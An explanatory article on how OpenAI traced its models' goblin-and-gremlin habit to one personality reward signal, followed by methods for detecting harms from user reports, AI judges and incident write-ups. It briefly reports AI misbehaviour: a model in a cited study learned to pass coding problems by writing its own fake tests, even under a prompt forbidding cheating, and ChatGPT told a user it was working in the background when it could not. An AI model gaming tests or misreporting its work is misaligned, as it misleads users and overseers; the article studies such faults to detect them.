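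## OpenAI's goblins: from reports of an odd habit to one reward signal

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, mostly as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward signal designed for a single optional personality. OpenAI had not published a similar analysis of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after the GPT-4o rollback.

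### What people noticed

Users first complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Since the model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how common "goblin" was before the launch. At the time, it didn't find the increases especially alarming.

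Staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced it to the reward signal. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal from training, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saw the goblins immediately. OpenAI then added an instruction against them to the model's prompt.

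In late April people outside the company found that instruction and began to guess why it was there. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user who said that the model "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'". *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from that time, describes an hour of experiments. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and ten conversations about fantasy produced no goblins. The post treats these results as evidence against training from human feedback as the cause and suggests that the coding persona was more likely. The blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few human raters must have loved goblins and that training had overemphasised their feedback. His guess was closer to OpenAI's account, although that account doesn't mention raters.

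The experiments were too small to detect a habit like this. If one answer in 50 mentions a goblin, there is an 82 per cent chance that a sample of ten answers will contain no mention. LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had enough traffic to plot the rise in goblin mentions.

The users' reports were accurate, but no one could identify the cause from them. A remark about gremlins is equally probable whether the habit comes from one reward signal, another, or the training data, so even a thousand such remarks couldn't show which was the cause.

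### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI found the cause by using its own traffic and training records, which no user could see. Another developer with similar records could follow the same steps and add a final one that OpenAI doesn't report.

1. Count the words in answers from each release. If they have become more common, the reports aren't just the result of people starting to notice goblins or joke about them. However, users may also be asking more questions about fantasy games.

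2. Split the count by product setting. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other. OpenAI points out that a general internet trend should have spread more evenly. But the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask different questions. The split shows where to look without showing that training was responsible.

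3. For each reward signal, compare the scores of outputs that contain the word with those of other outputs for the same task. Suppose a model writes eight answers to "why does my program crash?" and two of them blame goblins. If both groups average 7 on correctness, but the goblin answers average 8 on nerdy style and the rest 6, the style signal has an uplift of 2 and is the suspect. Keeping the task the same matters because a signal that simply gave high scores to fantasy stories would otherwise look suspicious too. OpenAI used Codex to help with this comparison, and the signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once.

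4. Follow the word through training, with and without the personality's prompt. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The prompt can't explain a rise in samples that didn't include it. Another signal could still have been pushing up both rates, which may be why OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

5. Train again without the suspected signal, change nothing else, and count the words. This would separate the signal from every other cause. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data, but it reports no training run in which only the signal changed.

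The percentages in news reports come from OpenAI's post. The Nerdy reward signal gave goblin answers a positive uplift in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how often individual goblin answers scored higher, or by how much.

If the words made no difference to the score, about half the datasets should show a positive uplift. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with a positive uplift in 16, and a fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 21 throws only about 1.3 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence if OpenAI searched through many signals, because among 50 signals unrelated to goblins, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one had a result at least this extreme. But coincidence is unlikely, because the signal that stood out was built for the personality where the goblins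 were concentrated.

The comparison also doesn't establish that the word "goblin" itself raised the scores. Answers that mentioned goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" and scoring the answers again, much as Fan and Yoon deleted text to see whether a grader still gave credit. The distinction hardly matters for deciding which signal to remove, because training on that signal would make goblins more common either way.

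### How the goblins got out

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But the same model parameters produce every personality, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. Stephan and colleagues had found the same problem with written comments. For example, a request about emails to a boss could also change how the model wrote other messages.

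OpenAI describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and OpenAI uses some of its output as examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

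A hypothetical case shows why removing the reward doesn't undo this. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the process that selects training examples keeps goblin answers 1.5 times as often as others. A model that imitates those examples faithfully will mention goblins in 1.5 answers per 1,000, and in about five per 1,000 after four rounds. If the developer then removes the preference for goblins, the rate stops growing but doesn't fall, because the examples still contain about five goblin answers per 1,000. To lower the rate, the developer also has to filter the examples.

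Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models, with OpenAI's goblins as one of their motivating cases. They trained the models under various system prompts on answers that all contained the word "goblin", then counted goblins in the models' answers under the training prompt and under others. In one experiment, they first trained some models on the goblin answers with no system prompt, the default condition. The figures are averages over three system prompts.

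| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, same system prompt | Answers with goblins, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without one first, then with one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Habits trained under a system prompt hardly appeared outside it, unless the model had already picked them up in its default condition. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that all the other personas share. Across 120 trained models, habits spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default state and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

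Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as one of their training prompts. The goblin habit learned under it stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others. If OpenAI's much larger models behave similarly, the Nerdy reward may not have been enough to spread the habit without goblins in the general training examples. That is a guess, since Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation and OpenAI used a reward.

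They did use reinforcement learning in another experiment, where a model could pass coding problems by writing its own fake test. It learned to do this under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. Afterwards, it cheated on 49.8 per cent of problems under that prompt and 53.6 per cent under one that told it not to cheat.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is an extra penalty during training:

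loss = task loss + w · difference between the old and new models' answers under the default prompt.

The difference is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Like the terms Stephan and colleagues used, the penalty is meant to protect old behaviour. When the researchers trained models to mention goblins under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent in one model and from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent in the other, without reducing them under the training prompt. In the coding experiment, it kept most of the improvement in accuracy, but it cut cheating to 0.2 per cent or less everywhere, including under the training prompt. A company that wanted a playful Nerdy personality might therefore find that the penalty suppressed the playfulness too.

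### Why GPT-5.5 still needed an instruction

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, although The Indian Express attributes the model's habit to "its 'Nerdy' personality mode". It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI retired Nerdy, mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking because users could no longer select the prompt that produced most of them. GPT-5.5 had learned the habit from its training data, so OpenAI could not remove it by retiring a personality.

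By the time OpenAI removed the reward signal, GPT-5.5 was already in training. As with GPT-4o, changing the prompt was quicker than retraining. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction in the Codex prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception for when they are clearly relevant. The instruction covers every animal, though OpenAI found that its models' mentions of frogs, for instance, were mostly legitimate.

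The instruction only hides the habit. LM Arena saw the creatures when it ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete it and "let the creatures run free". OpenAI doesn't report how often the model followed the instruction. Such instructions may not always work, since Zhao and colleagues found cheating even under a prompt that forbade it.

### Judges that look for unhappy users

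OpenAI needed two rounds of reports before it found the cause of the goblins, partly because employees had to notice the words themselves. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search for faults that nobody has named. OpenAI gives reasoning models, which it calls AI judges, past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, work out whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. Models then group the diagnoses into common themes.

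In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, with no backup. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT said it would work in the background, and the user waited for hours before it admitted that it couldn't.

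Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They are worth searching, but searching only them would miss many violations. For example, if mood worsened in 5 per cent of conversations, and 2 per cent of these contained a violation compared with 1 per cent of the rest, the search would cover less than a tenth of all violations.

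The signal sometimes works by luck. In one case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", a judge flagged a conversation because the user seemed distressed. The distress was in a message asking somebody for a gift card, which the user wanted ChatGPT to polish. On closer reading, the conversation looked like a possible romance scam.

The judges also rate the severity of each fault from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe). OpenAI tested the judges by comparing their ratings with human experts' labels on a mix of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 agreed with the experts most, followed by the older models o3 and then o1. The models ranked the same on F1, which combines the share of real faults found with the share of flags that are correct. The higher-ranked judges did better mainly because they missed fewer faults.

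The test set contained more bad behaviour than normal traffic does, so a larger share of a judge's flags would be wrong if it were used to count faults in normal traffic. Suppose a judge finds 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean conversations. If half the conversations contain a violation, 94 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one in 100 does, the figure falls to 14 per cent.

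OpenAI also ran this evaluation itself, using its own models to judge its own conversations by its own rules, and the post gives neither the underlying violation rates nor the F1 scores in its text. As a check, the judges did find known differences between releases without hints about what to look for, including that GPT-5 sounded less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements.

OpenAI uses worsening user mood only to choose which conversations to examine, not as a training target. Training a model to keep users cheerful would reward withholding bad news and, as with GPT-4o, flattery. A search for unhappy users could still easily miss flattery, since it tends to please people. It might also have missed the early goblins, because OpenAI says a single one could be charming.

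Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show which reward caused the behaviour. For example, the judges reported that ChatGPT asked for permission too often in a conversation where it ended almost every message with the same offer. To find the reward behind this habit, OpenAI still has to compare reward scores for answers with and without the offer.

### Keeping a record of each change

That comparison is much easier if the developer has kept the scores from each reward signal and a record of when and why each signal changed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposed a public document for recording such changes. It has six sections, covering the system's basic details, what the reward is supposed to achieve, whom the system affects, how the designers built it, how they tested it and how they will maintain it. Designers explain how they chose the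 scale of each reward term and list known cases of reward hacking. They also list "oversight metrics", which they monitor but keep out of the reward. Worsening mood, as OpenAI uses it, would be an oversight metric.

In the maintenance section, designers state how often they will review the report and which events will trigger an earlier review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or an audit request from a group with the right to make one. A changelog records each update, its date, what prompted it and what the designers learned. OpenAI's post contains much of what a changelog entry on the goblins would need, but it leaves out the weight of the Nerdy signal and who approved the signal's removal.

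No company appears to have adopted Reward Reports for a system it runs. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the main example, about Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, in correspondence with its designers. They also wrote reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert invites outsiders to write more, arguing that the burden falls on the public because private companies are largely unregulated. However, an outsider who recorded that ChatGPT talked about goblins could not have recorded which reward had gone up.

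Engineering guides have since given similar advice, without the public part. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models (2025)*, a survey, recommends treating rubrics, grader prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining scores as parts of the reward function, and storing a version of each with the reward model. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a practical guide to training language models, recommends logging the total reward for each output, the contribution of every term and the version of the reward code. The separate contributions show which term is responsible for reward hacking, which the total can't reveal because it goes up when hacking succeeds.

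The guide also recommends watching for words that suddenly become more common. Such a check could have found the goblins before any user did, but only if it covered the whole vocabulary, because nobody would have thought to list "goblin" in advance. With 20,000 words and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would produce about 200 false alarms each time it ran. Somebody would then have to read the examples and decide, for instance, which mentions of frogs were appropriate.

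## When complaint counts show a real pattern of harm

A company usually can't count harms the way OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in its own traffic. If a delivery robot knocks someone over, the company may learn of it only if that person reports it. The number of reports therefore depends both on how often the robots harm people and on how often those people report it.

Suppose the robots serve two districts.

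| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deliveries that harm someone | 1% | 2% |
| Harms | 10 | 20 |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 5% |
| Reports | 2 | 1 |

District B suffers twice as much harm as District A but sends half as many reports. If the company sets each district's penalty weights in proportion to its complaints, the robots will drive more gently in A, where they do less damage. More data won't correct this, because after a million deliveries in each district the company will still have about 2,000 reports from A and 1,000 from B.

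### Shares of reports and shares of users

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out what such reports can prove when nobody knows the reporting rates. They aim to find groups that a system harms unusually often, while reports are still coming in. A group can be any set of people the database can identify, such as women over 65 or everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine.

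For each group G, the test compares the group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of the system's users, μ⁰, which the database's administrator is assumed to know. The test raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that μ is more than β times μ⁰. The administrator chooses β, the degree of over-representation that counts as suspicious.

District A has half the deliveries and two thirds of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.33. By Bayes' rule,

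relative risk of G = (μ / μ⁰) / (ρ_G / ρ),

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, ρ_G is the number of reports per harm in the group, and ρ is the same number for everyone. District A sends 0.2 reports per harm and the two districts together send 0.1, so A's relative risk is 1.33 / 2 = 0.67. This is correct, since its harm rate of 1 per cent is two thirds of the 1.5 per cent average.

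Nobody knows ρ_G exactly, but an upper limit on it is enough. If the group sends at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, and is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then its relative risk is at least β/b. In an example from Dai and colleagues, b = 1.25 and β = 1.75, so the relative risk is at least 1.4.

The test can give a wrong conclusion if the assumed limit is too low. The true value of b for District A is 2. If the company assumed b = 1.25, it would calculate a relative risk of at least 1.07 and wrongly decide that A suffers more harm than average. District B can never trigger an alarm at any β above 1, because it is under-represented among the reports. The test therefore cannot detect a group that suffers a lot of harm but rarely reports it.

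A second formula gives the group's harm rate directly:

harm rate ≥ (β − f) / (t − f).

Here t is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and f is the rate of false reports among unharmed members, both divided by the average number of reports per user. The formula requires t to be larger than f. In one illustration, Dai and colleagues set β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, which gives a harm rate of at least 50 per cent. They call these assumptions generous, and t is usually far larger for rare harms. In District A, t is 0.2 / 0.0015 = 133, which would imply a harm rate of only about 0.4 per cent with β and f unchanged.

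### Checking after every report

An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. An administrator who looks again after every report has many more chances to see a pattern that isn't there. With the usual 5 per cent threshold and ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent, and it keeps growing with further looks. Doctors running clinical trials are also tempted to look early. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with explaining the problem in terms clinical researchers without statistical training could follow.

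Dai and colleagues solve it with a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. Afterwards,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ·(x − β·μ⁰)),

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

Suppose cyclists are 10 per cent of the people the robots meet, and the company sets β = 2. The test then checks whether cyclists send more than 20 per cent of the reports. With λ = 1, a report from a cyclist multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If cyclists send 20 per cent of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the expected wealth stays the same. If they send less, the expected wealth falls.

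By Ville's inequality, wealth that doesn't grow on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. This limit holds however often the company checks, so it can check after each report and raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 10, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10 per cent. Four reports in a row from cyclists would be enough, since 1.8⁴ is about 10.5. This example keeps λ fixed, but in the real test a standard algorithm adjusts it after each report, using only the reports so far.

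Testing many groups creates more chances for false alarms. Dai and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the wealth for any one of them has to reach 290 instead of 10. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching this 29-fold higher threshold takes only ten cyclists in a row instead of four.

Dai and colleagues also try a simpler test that counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the permitted share by a margin. After 100 reports, the permitted share for cyclists is 20 reports. The test raises an alarm at 39 if cyclists are the only group tested and at 43 if they are one of 29. A variant with a smaller margin usually raises an alarm sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports, so they don't let it raise one before a minimum number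 of reports.

The analysis of all three tests assumes that reports are independent, so ten copies of one cyclist's email could raise an alarm even with the correction for 29 groups.

### Vaccines and mortgages

The first trial on real data used reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US government database that combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Later research had established that the risk was highest in young men. Using 29 groups defined by age and sex, Dai and colleagues replayed the reports in their original order to see when each test would have found this. The table gives the total number of reports received before each alarm and the date of the alarm in 2021.

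| Test | Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Counting, full guarantee | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |

Every test raised an alarm for the older group first, partly because children aged 12 to 15 could not get the vaccine until May. The tests needed few reports for a finding this important, but the number depends on the order in which the reports arrived. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, the approximate test raised an alarm within 100 reports every time, the betting test did so about 80 times, and the test with the full guarantee about 20 times.

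The researchers also had hindsight in the replay, since they already knew which side effect to look for. They point out that doctors' case studies in early 2021 could have directed an administrator to myocarditis. Without that hint, the administrator might have to watch 1,000 side effects in each of 29 groups. In the cyclist example, that many tests would raise the number of consecutive reports needed from 10 to 22, which is still manageable.

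Dai and colleagues chose β = 2 by assuming that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. If that assumption holds, an alarm for over-representation by a factor of two shows that the vaccine causes some myocarditis in the group, but not how much.

The second trial used 2019 data on US mortgage applications, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No database of complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one from about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one version, refused applicants with healthy finances complained 90 per cent of the time and those with the worst finances 10 per cent. Another version reversed these rates, so that most complaints came from people the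 lender had better reasons to refuse. The table shows averages for the betting test.

| Who reports most | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the group found | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused reports | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
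| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In the slowest case, one run in 100 had still raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.)

The alarm came soonest when the reports were least reliable, so a quick alarm is not a sign of good evidence. Still, the groups it flagged had a real problem, even when poor reporters dominated. The theory didn't guarantee this, because one group in that version sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. With β = 1.2, the theory guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.2 / 2.7 = 0.44. The result is encouraging, but it may depend on how harm and reporting happened to vary in these data.

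At β = 1.2, the approximate counting test needed only 60 to 85 reports, but the groups it found had somewhat lower relative risks, between 1.50 and 1.62. The counting test with the full guarantee needed 1,065 to 2,002 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend the betting test as a compromise, starting with a low β and raising it later. Rerunning it on the same reports with a higher β is statistically valid. They also show that when two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests can be expected to find the larger one first.

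### How drug-safety monitoring handles uneven reporting

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of drug side effects went unreported. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. No single factor can correct the counts for missing reports, because a rate of 94 per cent implies multiplying them by about 17, a rate of 82 per cent by about 6, and a rate of 98 per cent by 50.

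Analysts often avoid the problem by comparing reports with other reports from the same source. The result is a disproportionality ratio. Suppose 4 per cent of deliveries arrive late in both districts, and people report lateness as readily as they report harm. District A then sends 8 reports of lateness along with its 2 of harm, and District B sends 2 along with its 1. One common version, the reporting odds ratio, is

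(harm reports from B / lateness reports from B) / (harm reports from A / lateness reports from A) = (1/2) / (2/8) = 2.

District B does have twice the harm rate, although it sent fewer reports of every kind. The calculation works because each district's reporting rate affects both of its counts, so it cancels out. In drug safety, the two districts would be two drugs, or one drug and all the others, and harm and lateness would be two side effects.

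The ratio also depends on assumptions. If deliveries in B were late half as often as in A, B's ratio would be twice A's even if the rate of harm were the same. A local news story about a robot hitting a child could also raise the ratio in one district by prompting people there to report more harms but not more late soup.

A ratio based on so few reports is also very unstable. One more harm report from B would raise it from 2 to 4. Drug-safety analysts therefore use shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards "nothing unusual" when it rests on few reports. A simple form is

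shrunk ratio = (observed reports + ½) / (expected reports + ½).

The expected number of harm reports from B is the number it would send if harm made up the same share of reports everywhere. Of the 13 reports, 3 concern harm, and B sent 3 reports in total, so the expected number is 3 × 3/13 = 0.69. B actually sent 1, so the plain ratio of observed to expected is 1.44. The shrunk ratio is (1 + 0.5) / (0.69 + 0.5) = 1.26. With 100 times as many reports of each kind, the shrunk ratio would also be 1.44. Shrinkage matters most for very rare events. For example, one report where 0.01 was expected gives a plain ratio of 100 but a shrunk ratio of 2.9.

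The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports, uses the logarithm of this shrunk ratio. Adding the two halves has the same effect as starting from a Bayesian prior centred on a ratio of 1, so a few reports change the estimate only slightly, just as one complaint only slightly changed the penalty for harsh stops. Shrinkage makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, but it does not correct for bias.

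### Collecting the reports

All of these calculations require reports about the same system to be collected in one place, with some information about who sent them. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the designers of a reporting scheme have to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results.

Jessica Dai, who led the work on the sequential tests, also led the proposal for aggregated individual reporting that used the GPT-4o rollback as an example. Under the proposal, people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate that system, and certain results lead to action. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The developer can fix the system but may prefer to ignore the results, while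 an outside body may have to rely on publicity or the courts.

Two US databases show why the second part matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database. The vaccine database, by contrast, exists to detect unusual frequencies, and its administrators have found several side effects that way. Most public collections of AI incidents can't be used this way, because they consist of news stories about many systems and don't record how many people used each one.

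Dai and colleagues revised the proposal in June 2026, and a conference version is titled *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. They still know of no public reporting scheme for AI systems in mainstream use. The revision mentions a study of posts in a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, in which descriptions of using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted this growth almost as it happened, but couldn't have told from the posts how common such use was or whether GPT-4o caused the growth.

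Dai and colleagues' main worry about the data is that people may not report, or may report in bad faith, as in coordinated campaigns of hostile product reviews. One remedy is to pay for good reports, but the administrator often can't check which reports are true. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) therefore proposes paying people when their yes-or-no report agrees with the combined result and fining them when it doesn't. The designer adjusts the ratio of reward to fine so that people earn more by reporting what they saw than by guessing from what is usually true.

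Paying people when their reports agree can reward collusion. Suppose two people each get £5 if both report harm, £1 if both report no harm, and nothing if they disagree. They earn the most by both reporting harm, whatever happened. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) shows that a scheme which compares each report with only one other is always open to this kind of collusion. Comparing each report with several others lets the designer add conditions that deter lying.

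Agreement is also an odd test for the harms in this example. If a robot injures 2 customers in 100, an honest report of injury will disagree with nearly everyone else's experience. Fining the injured customer for disagreeing with the majority would discourage the most important reports. Dai and colleagues have begun to jointly model how to reward useful reports and what can be inferred from reports that are not a random sample, but they describe this as work in progress.

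### Doctors' comments on AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that health workers in a large US hospital system submitted about their AI scribe. The workers could describe problems in their own words, and the researchers could compare the scribe's text with the edits. The researchers grouped similar comments by computer and also read the comments for risks to patients. Both approaches pointed to transcription errors, most importantly those about medication and treatment.

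In the presentation *AI and the Clinical Note*, Yazdany, one of the researchers, describes such an error. After a patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, her doctor decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

The feedback is good evidence that these errors happen, but the researchers say more work is needed to establish how large the risk is. They noticed that some clinicians gave much more feedback than others, and they didn't correct for this. Doctors also can only report errors they have noticed, so the database is likely to miss the errors that stay in the record and reach the patient. A survey of clinicians' reporting habits wouldn't reveal this gap. If doctors come to trust the scribe and check its notes less carefully, reports could fall while harmful errors rise.

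The hospital can still act on a pattern in the comments, for example by telling the manufacturer that the scribe makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, or by warning its doctors to check those lines. If it also knew how many notes of each type the scribe had written, it could run a sequential test with the note types as groups, which could justify an alarm about one of them.

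The manufacturer could not tell from the alarm how heavily to penalise a medication error in training. The test counts reports, so a report of a misspelt drug name counts the same as a report of "Continue tacrolimus" if both fall under the same heading. Even with a precise estimate that one note in 500 contains a medication error, the manufacturer would still need to know how much harm each error does and how many extra minutes of a doctor's time are worth spending to prevent one.

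## From an incident write-up to a penalty or a rule

A count of injuries can't tell an engineer how to change a robot, but a description of one injury might. Suppose someone at the delivery company files this write-up:

"On Tuesday at 3.20 p.m., Robot 14 cut through the school car park instead of going round by the road. A boy on a scooter came out from behind a van, and the robot hit him and broke his wrist."

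To turn this write-up into a penalty, an engineer needs to know what the robot did, in what circumstances, why, how much harm resulted and how often the same behaviour leads to such harm. The write-up clearly describes the behaviour and the circumstances. It records the injury, but not how heavily to count it. It doesn't give the cause, which could be a reward that favours shortcuts or a camera covered in mud. It can't give the frequency, because that depends on how many times robots crossed the car park without hitting anyone.

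### How well language models read such reports

A company with thousands of write-ups will probably have a language model extract these facts. The largest tests of this use police descriptions of road crashes. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a commercial model called Jev, which chooses answers from a fixed list and attaches a probability to each. Jev answered 27 questions on 195,857 crash descriptions from Texas. Its F1, the measure OpenAI used for its judges, was 0.908 against 2,416 human judgments. One large general-purpose model scored 0.059 higher, and another did about as well as Jev.

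These figures measure whether the model correctly interpreted the officer's description. The human coders based their answers on that description, so if an officer wrongly wrote that a driver had fallen asleep, "asleep" was the correct answer.

Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, got results that look much worse. They gave six leading models the descriptions of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and compared the answers with the official records. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the records less often than a program that always picked the commonest answer. (If 90 per cent of crashes happen on dry roads, a program that always answers "dry" is right 90 per cent of the time without reading anything.)

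Agreement between the model and the official record was highest for the type of collision and the involvement of pedestrians or cyclists. It was lowest for light, road surface and roadworks, perhaps partly because officers don't bother to write down that the road was dry. Bharati and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the model, the record or a thin description caused a mismatch. Rafe and Das checked model output against both official records and the text itself, and found that agreement with the records understated how faithfully the model read the text, typically by 0.26 on the kappa scale of agreement.

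The evidence for AI incidents is thinner. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with human raters. On injuries involving automated vehicles, the model's average kappa with the raters was 0.69, compared with 0.56 among the raters themselves. On chatbot incidents, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Each comparison used only three or four pairings of the model with a person. One rater agreed with the model so perfectly that the researchers suspect the model's labels had leaked.

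*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify which of 171 work tasks were involved in each of 286 incidents. The model's kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, below the reference level they had set. Most of its mistakes were plausible-sounding tasks from a different line of work, which a quick check could easily miss.

The style of the source matters too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted 6,639 incidents by a vote of three language models. Of these, 6,297 came from technical security advisories and 342 from news-style summaries of harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The paper treats its counts for the news-style group as less reliable.

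Estimates of severity and frequency can be wrong even if the model reads every report correctly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, had 3,805 reports of 815 incidents when Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used it in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. Counting each report as an incident would overstate the total almost fivefold. In one incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to the database's summary, 24 workers were hospitalized, while according to one of the linked news reports, 54 workers needed treatment and another was in critical condition. Russo and colleagues propose matching reports to incidents by the similarity of their text, which would help count incidents but wouldn't settle how many people were hurt.

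### One injury, several causes

Safety engineers often look for causes with a fault tree. It starts from the harm and branches down into the events that could have led to it, joined by AND if all of them were necessary and by OR if any one was enough. The boy's injury required the robot to be in the car park AND to fail to stop. It might have failed to stop because of a muddy camera OR a van in the way OR weak brakes. A higher penalty for using car parks addresses only the robot's presence there, so if the camera was the problem, the robot could still hit somebody on the road.

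*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early attempt to automate this. In 2024 Simon Mylius demonstrated fault-tree analysis of AI incidents, using language models to infer candidate causes from the reports. These causes are hypotheses, and a short news story usually fits many of them.

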